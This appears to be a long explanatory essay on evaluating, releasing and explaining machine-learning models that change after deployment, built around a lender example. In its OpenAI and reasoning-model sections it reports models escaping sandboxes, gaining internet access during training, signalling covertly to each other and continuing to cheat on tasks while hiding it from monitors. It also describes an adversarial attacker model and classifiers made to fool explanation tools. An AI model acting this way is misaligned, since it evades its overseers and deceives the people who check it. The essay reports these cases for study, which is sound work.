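Here the candidate is stricter than the current rule, so the lender still makes the 100 disputed loans and will find out in a year whether they were good. If the candidate were more lenient, the lender would refuse the disputed applicants and never find out whether they would have repaid, however long the shadow run lasted. Shadow mode also can't show how applicants would react to the new rule, because none of them has experienced it.

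### A lower bound, or no solution

The lender can judge a stricter candidate model without waiting a year, by applying it to old applications and looking up what happened. Suppose the candidate would have earned 20 per application on 10,000 of these, while the current model earns 10. Before replacing the current model, the lender wants to know how much of the difference could be luck.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned this into an algorithm. It splits the records in two, then uses one part to find a promising policy and the other to calculate a lower bound on that policy's true average reward, with, say, 95% confidence. If the bound is above the required level, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the operator keeps the current policy. The chance of returning a policy that falls below the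 required level is then at most 5%.

The answer can depend on which bound the operator uses. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the decisions are independent and the rewards stay within a known range. For $n$ decisions with rewards between $a$ and $b$, the lower bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$\hat V - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the lender this is 20 − 12.2 = 7.8, so the algorithm finds no solution. A bound that treats the average as normally distributed gives about 17.2 if 94% of the candidate's borrowers repay, so the candidate passes easily. This bound is usually close to the truth with this much data, but it can be too optimistic when the worst losses are rare and not yet in the records. When Thomas and his co-authors tested both kinds of bound, the stricter kind needed much more data before it returned anything.

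More lenient candidates are far harder to clear for release. If a candidate approves people whom the old policy approved only 5% of the time, the inverse propensity weights reach 20. The lender would then need about six million decisions, or 115 years of applications, for Hoeffding's bound to come within 10 of the estimate. "No solution" therefore often means that the records contain too little data to tell whether the candidate is acceptable, and the lender would need to run a trial.

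Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the idea beyond profit in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more measures $g_i$ of undesirable behaviour, each of which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The designer then looks for an algorithm $a$ that does well on the main objective $f$ while satisfying

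$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i$$

for every $i$, where $D$ is the data and $\delta_i$ is the risk that the user accepts. The lender could require, for instance, that the model overestimate default risk by no more than two points for any group.

In one test, the researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Ordinary regression methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit but were slightly less accurate.

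The guarantee covers only the behaviours that someone has defined, and assumes that future cases resemble the records. It also holds for only one test, on previously unused data. With weekly tests, the risk of releasing a bad candidate builds up over the year, as false alarms do in weekly tests for drift. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the lender would need to limit the risk to about 0.1% per test, which takes 2.3 times as much data as a 5% limit per test under Hoeffding's bound.

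### Release to a few, monitor and roll back

A candidate that passes can start on a small random share of cases. If the lender gives it 5% of applications, it makes 2,600 decisions before the first outcomes arrive, compared with 52,000 under a full release. If it earns 10 less per application than the old model, the lender loses 26,000 instead of 520,000. But if it earns 10 more, the lender misses out on 494,000 in profit by starting small.

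The lender should assign people to a model by verified identity. If it chose a model at random for each application, a fraudster could reapply until they got the weaker one. Some services can't split their users. Ride-hailing customers in the same city share drivers, so a new matching rule for half of them would also affect the other half. Behdin and colleagues describe how Lyft instead used "switchback" experiments, which alternate between the old and new policies over time.

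Before the release, the operator should write down which results would make it stop the release. The lender expects the candidate to approve half of its applicants. If that is right, the approval rate after 200 applications would fall outside 40–60% by chance less than 1% of the time, so a rate outside that range would be a good reason to pause, and the lender could see it within a month. Missed payments take longer to appear, and defaults take a year. Writing the limits down first makes it harder for a team that wants the update to succeed to explain away bad results.

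Rolling back means returning to an earlier version. This is quick only if that version is still running and receiving the data it needs, so it makes sense to keep the old model in shadow mode for a while after the switch. The old model may also be out of date, in which case it might be better to have loan officers make the decisions. A rollback changes only future decisions, so the lender would still have any bad loans it had already made.

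### How often should a deployed system change?

These checks take time, and a system that updates every few hours can't go through all of them. Behdin and colleagues think updating too rarely is the larger mistake. They list four ways conditions change after release: the system's own decisions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, the operator's goals change, and cases arrive that no training set contained. A fixed policy gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, and then the decline starts again. They prefer a learner that decides for itself when and how to update.

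One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor updates it every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show what weekly updates would have achieved with the same feedback.

One argument against frequent updates is that they make validation harder, because test results apply only to the version tested. If a lender updated its model every week, the live version would always be about 52 versions ahead of the newest one with known loan outcomes. Frequent updates also weaken accountability. If the lender updated every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, and received a complaint about a six-month-old decision, it would have to find the version that produced it among nearly 900. An attacker's false feedback would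 also reach live decisions sooner, leaving less time for anyone to spot it.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it decays and needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. They are right that freezing a model doesn't remove the risk, but they limit their claim to systems whose feedback "exists and can be trusted", and feedback in adversarial settings often can't be trusted. They also suggest that practitioners ask whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. The lender can retrain cheaply in minutes. It has to wait a year for outcomes, but continual updating wouldn't shorten that wait, so by this test the lender has little reason to switch.

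### Learning through memory

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by storing lessons as text and looking them up later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with simulated bank customers. An AI agent had to resolve 97 requests by finding the right rules among roughly 700 policy documents. It attempted each request four times, each in a new conversation.

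After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and could search its rules in later conversations. In one version, it learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| What the agent kept between attempts | Success rate, Mistral Large | Success rate, Claude Sonnet 5 |
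|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Rules learned from success or failure | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Rules learned from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the requests in all four attempts. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once, and with success-or-failure feedback it solved five. But the rules learned from corrections were less dependable. After solving a request with them, the agent solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the version with success-or-failure feedback.

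The test favoured memory because the feedback was always correct and the same requests came back three times, so the results don't show whether the rules would help with new kinds of request. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Even the best version failed about 60% of the time.

Memory did much worse in a test with an attacker. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to talk another, the small Qwen3-8B, into breaking its instructions, and adapted as the defender improved. Across 100 scenarios, the defender followed its instructions 27.2% of the time with no learning, 24.1% when it could read examples from earlier scenarios, and 75.2% with the best method of updating its weights. Raw examples are a cruder kind of memory than well-written rules, so this result doesn't settle whether updating weights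 is better than memory in general. Weight updates also carried a risk. With another of the training methods, reusing old conversations helped up to a point, but reusing them for longer made performance collapse.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines written lessons with weight updates. A model writes down lessons from use, then is trained on them, and the cycle repeats. In two text-based games, written lessons alone stopped helping as they filled the space the model could read, and training them into the weights raised performance further. An operator could read the lessons and remove bad ones before training, though the games don't show how well this would work with thousands of real users.

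Several risks remain even when the weights are frozen. A false rule in memory can change a decision just as a poisoned weight can, and sooner. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, once a new rule passes some automatic filters, every agent connected to the same memory can retrieve it. A correct rule can be wrongly applied to a case that only looks similar, or stay in use after the bank's policy has changed. Stored lessons may also contain private details about customers. Bad rules are easier to fix than bad weights, however, because people can read a rule and delete it.

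An operator should therefore treat the model and its memory as one candidate and test them together. Freezing the memory need not reduce performance much. Mistral Large had its best result, 28.9%, with a frozen copy of the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected.

### How OpenAI stages its models

The most capable models can pose a risk even before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days.

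OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. In the research stage, models train and run in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the models can reach. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, the public can use them. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring at first, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than a promise to review them.

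Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI is replacing live internet access during training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI also had its own agents attack the new barriers. Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and some found a way to signal to each other through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for models trying to collaborate. It's good that the company found these problems itself, but they show why a sandbox can't be the only safeguard.

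OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. Most of this is the company's own account, but there may soon be independent evidence, because four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will get access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

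OpenAI replays old conversations to predict how a new model will behave with the public. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They keep each conversation unchanged up to a certain point, then have the new model write the next response. They count the bad responses to estimate how often these will occur after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

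Real conversations are useful for testing because a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though not always for the better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is meant to check obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

People wrote the replayed messages to the previous model, so replay can't show where a conversation would go after the candidate's reply, or how users would change their habits over several months. Replay can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a replay of 100,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Developers also have to decide which problems to look for. Replaying messages through the flattering GPT-4o update would have helped only if OpenAI had checked the responses for flattery.

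### What the law requires when a model changes

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that learn after release to eliminate feedback loops from biased outputs, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any that remain. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so this would apply to the lender in the EU. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from that category.

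A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the developer set out in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The lender could therefore avoid a new assessment for each monthly retraining by documenting the process in the first one, including the tests and limits that each new version must meet. Using the same model to screen tenants would be a new purpose and would need a new assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in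 products that EU safety law already covers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

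An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows the user how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients in a study, and experts could assess the size of the left ventricle from 237 of the scans. The authorisation included a plan for later changes. Under such a plan, a manufacturer could retrain its software on more scans and release the new version once it passed the agreed tests, but would have to apply again before adding a feature that diagnoses disease.

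US regulators give banks guidance on models rather than approving them in advance. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should still validate and monitor their models and control changes to them, with more effort on the more important models. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that learns from stored lessons, like the one in the banking test.

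## How can decisions be explained when the model keeps changing?

A refused applicant may want to know why the lender refused them and what would change the answer. If a second application also fails, they may want to know why the model changed in between. The reason for the first refusal stays true after the model is updated, but advice on how to get approved can become false, because a later version will assess the next application. To explain why the model changed, the lender needs a record of which data it learned from and who approved the update, since the model's weights don't contain this information.

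### What the law requires

Two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitle people to notice of the reasons for a refusal, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to send specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires the principal reasons, and a lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. But it can write "high debt" and offer no advice, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation doesn't require it to explain how a factor counted against someone.

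In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

An Austrian case settled what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer must be able to use the explanation to understand and challenge the decision, according to the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" (judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on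 credit scoring*). A complicated formula is not enough on its own, but the court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

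The words "actually applied" matter to a lender that updates its model every week, because explaining today's model doesn't answer a customer's question about a refusal from six months ago.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a harmful decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them this right. It is unclear in late 2026 whether a refused borrower can use it yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this year's amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part.

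### Advice that an update breaks

Suppose the lender approves an application if

$$2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} \ge 50,$$

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 35. The lender refuses her and tells her to cut her debt to 10, and she spends eight months doing so. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained its model, which now multiplies debt by 4. She scores 80 − 40 = 40, and the lender refuses her again.

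She is better off than if she had ignored the advice, because she would then score only 20. But she did what the lender told her to, and now she has to cut her debt to 7.5.

How often retraining invalidates such advice varies widely by dataset and model type. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model, generated advice for the people it rejected, and then trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, when both models were logistic regressions, the second rejected about 97% or 98% of the people who would have followed the advice, depending on how the advice was generated. With gradient-boosted trees, it rejected fewer than 1%. On a German credit dataset and its corrected version, the figures were 4% or 8% for logistic regression and 35% or 37% for random forests. The second model was usually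 at least as accurate as the first, so invalidated advice isn't a sign of a bad update.

A lender could also invalidate advice it has already given by retraining its model on the same data. Black, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained a neural network on the German credit data and then 100 more that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 35% to 61% of the advice based on the first network failed on the others, depending on the method that produced it. Removing a single person from the training data invalidated 20% to 41%.

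Advice can stop working even if the model stays the same. If the lender tells the applicant to pay off 5, and interest adds 1 to her debt while she saves, she ends up with a debt of 11 and a score of 47. Telling her to reduce the debt to 10 would have been safer. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) simulated such changes on loan data with an artificial trend. At the latest date tested, the best method that ignored time gave advice that worked for about 39% of people, compared with about 72% for a method that forecast how people's circumstances would change. The forecasting method depends on a good forecast, and it did worse on data about reoffending, where it underestimated the trend.

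### Robust recourse

A lender can try to give advice that will survive an update. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR, which looks for the advice $x''$ that solves

$$\min_{x''}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(M_\delta(x''),1)+\lambda\,c(x,x'').$$

Here $x$ describes the applicant now, and $\Delta$ is the set of possible changes to the model. The loss $\ell$ is large if the changed model $M_\delta$ would refuse someone who had followed the advice. The term $c$ measures how much the applicant has to change, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that term gets. ROAR finds the worst change to the model for the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats.

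If the lender in the example expects the weight on debt to stay between 3 and 4, it should tell the applicant from the start to cut her debt to 7.5, which means paying off 7.5 instead of 5. If the weight on income might also fall from 2 to 1.8, she has to pay off 9.5, almost twice the original amount. If it might fall to 1.2, paying off everything would leave her with a score of 48, so no advice about debt alone is safe.

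The table compares ROAR with the lowest-cost ordinary method in Upadhyay and colleagues' tests of logistic regression. Cost is the total change in a person's scaled features, so it can be compared only within a row.

| Data and what changed | Ordinary advice: cost | Ordinary advice: still works | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, after corrections | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
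| US small-business loans, later years | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Portuguese students, another school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR doesn't substantially increase how much people have to change, but in these results it requires between two and almost four times as much change as one ordinary method. ROAR compares better with another ordinary method, which required slightly more change than ROAR on the small-business loans and still failed 69% of the time.

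Some of the extra cost arises because ROAR improves its advice in small steps and can stop at a poor solution. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) finds the best robust advice for linear models by solving two simpler problems for each feature, one in which its weight rises and one in which it falls. Its "price" combines the applicant's cost with the loss under the worst model. ROAR's price was 21% to 100% above the optimum on the German credit data and 63% to 2,500% above it on the small-business loans. The proof assumes that the worst change affects a single weight. This holds when the limit is on the sum of the changes, as in these comparisons, but not for every measure of change that the paper claims to cover.

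Rawal and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that advice asking for smaller changes fails more often because it leaves people closer to the cut-off. But in neural networks, Black and colleagues found that the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failures, so bigger changes aren't always safer. They look instead for advice that takes people to where the model is confident and its confidence changes gradually. On the German credit data, this reduced failures from 56% to 7% when only the starting weights changed, although people had to change about 2.6 times as much.

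### Who should bear the cost of an update?

Robust recourse requires extra effort from applicants to allow for changes that the lender chooses to make. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) show that this burden can also be uneven across groups. In experiments on 39 datasets, advice that stayed valid after model updates tended to steer people towards profiles that were common among successful applicants. These profiles mostly reflect the majority, so in most settings more robust advice was associated with larger differences between groups in the effort required.

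They propose that the lender train several equally good models and use the one that honours the most past advice. If each model has an independent chance $p$ of honouring one person's advice, the chance that at least one of $k$ models does is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each of ten models independently has a 50% chance of keeping her advice valid, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. But the lender has to use the same model for everyone, and the one that keeps her advice valid may invalidate someone else's. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when about half of the advice would otherwise have stayed valid, and did little when nearly all of it would have failed. The method also can't help if debt has really become riskier, because no equally good model would then give debt its old weight.

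The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, whatever the new model predicts. Suppose it refuses 400 people a week and 5% of them follow the advice and return, which makes 1,040 loans a year. If 88% of these borrowers repay, the lender loses 20 per loan on average, or 20,800 in total. That is 4% of the 520,000 it earns in a year under its baseline policy. This seems a reasonable price, but the lender should state an expiry date and check that people have paid off their debts. If a recession cut repayment to 70%, the promise would cost 208,000, so the lender may also want to limit how many loans it covers.

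### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

The rule in the example is inherently interpretable, because anyone can work out the score and see what each number contributes. With a neural network, the lender needs a separate tool to produce explanations. One popular tool, LIME, tests the network on altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the results. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, since one that always matched the network would be equivalent to it.

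This error can be large. In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, one ordinary method gave advice that always worked on the original logistic regression. When they used LIME to apply the method to a neural network trained on the German credit data, only 16% of the advice worked, even before any update to the network.

A simple model may be less accurate. In Rawal and colleagues' tests, logistic regression was right 71% of the time on the German credit data, compared with 74% for the best complex model. On the bail data, the figures were 94% and 100%. A lender might accept the three-point gap on the credit data in return for reliable explanations. But using a simple model doesn't ensure that advice stays valid when the model changes, as both the worked example and the bail data show.

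A dishonest operator can also manipulate explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with classifiers that could recognise altered copies of a case, because the copies often look unlike any real person. These classifiers used race to decide real cases, including those of criminal defendants, and a harmless feature to decide the copies. The explanations often named the harmless feature instead of race. SHAP, another popular tool, was harder to fool than LIME but still vulnerable. An auditor therefore needs access to the model and its real decisions, as well as its explanations.

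The reasons for a decision can also differ between equally accurate models, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a typical approved applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 10, so the refused applicant has 5 less income and 5 more debt. Under the original rule, the extra debt lowers her score by 15 points and the lower income by 10, so debt is the main reason. An equally accurate rule might multiply income by 3 and debt by 2, with a cut-off of 95. It would also refuse her, but mainly because of her income. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found such contradictions among models with very similar accuracy. Someone who applies before and after an update could therefore get two different reasons, both correct, even if their finances haven't changed.

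### Can a language model explain itself?

A language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed an answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so current rates may differ.

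Further training can change how well a model's reasoning matches the cause of its decision. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers, its reasoning mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. By contrast, Guan, Wang and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that ordinary reinforcement learning had not made reasoning much less useful for detecting misbehaviour in the models they examined.

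The danger therefore seems greatest when developers reward the explanation itself. A lender that trained a model on applicants' ratings of its explanations might get reasons that applicants like instead of the real ones. A better check is to change one fact and rerun the same frozen model, several times if its answers vary. If removing the applicant's debt never changes the refusal, the lender shouldn't give debt as the sole reason.

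### Records for reconstructing a decision

None of these checks is possible if the lender no longer has the model that made the decision. The lender needs to save the following for each case, or once per model version when many cases share the same version.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version, including code, cut-off and any stored lessons | Running the same rule again |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Reproducing the score after a credit file has changed |
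| Propensity and the result of any random draw | Showing whether chance affected the decision, and evaluating other policies |
| Feedback used to train the version | Tracing a change in the weights to its source, and finding false data |
| Test results and the name of whoever approved the update | Showing why the lender thought the change was acceptable |
| Reasons and advice sent to the applicant | Checking and honouring what the lender promised |

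A year's 52,000 applications take up about half a gigabyte at 10 kilobytes each, so storage is cheap. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the records contain people's financial details. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep application records for 25 months in consumer cases, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that this duty also covers incomplete applications. The lender should also rerun a few old decisions each month, since a missing software library could stop a saved model from running.

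Even complete records don't show which data caused a change. If the weight on debt rises from 3 to 4, the lender can retrain the old model on many random resamples of its old data. If the weight often reaches 4, chance may explain the change. If it stays near 3, the new loans are a more likely cause, and the lender can look for the defaults that may have raised the weight.

### Do explanations help people cheat?

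Applicants can learn a lot about a rule from exact advice. In the two-feature example, two applicants who compare their advice can work out the whole approval line. In the earlier experiment in Kenya, revealing the rule made standard models less accurate, which suggests that lenders have reason to worry.

Frequent model updates would make leaked advice less useful to cheats, but also to honest applicants, who may need months to pay off a debt. A lender can separate the two groups better by checking whether an applicant's changes are real and by recommending steps that make repayment more likely.

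The objection is stronger for fraud detection, because criminals can often change whatever triggered a block. A payment company could tell customers that it blocked a purchase as suspected fraud and let them confirm their identity, without revealing the exact signal. It should still keep the full reason on record so a reviewer can check it if an honest customer complains.
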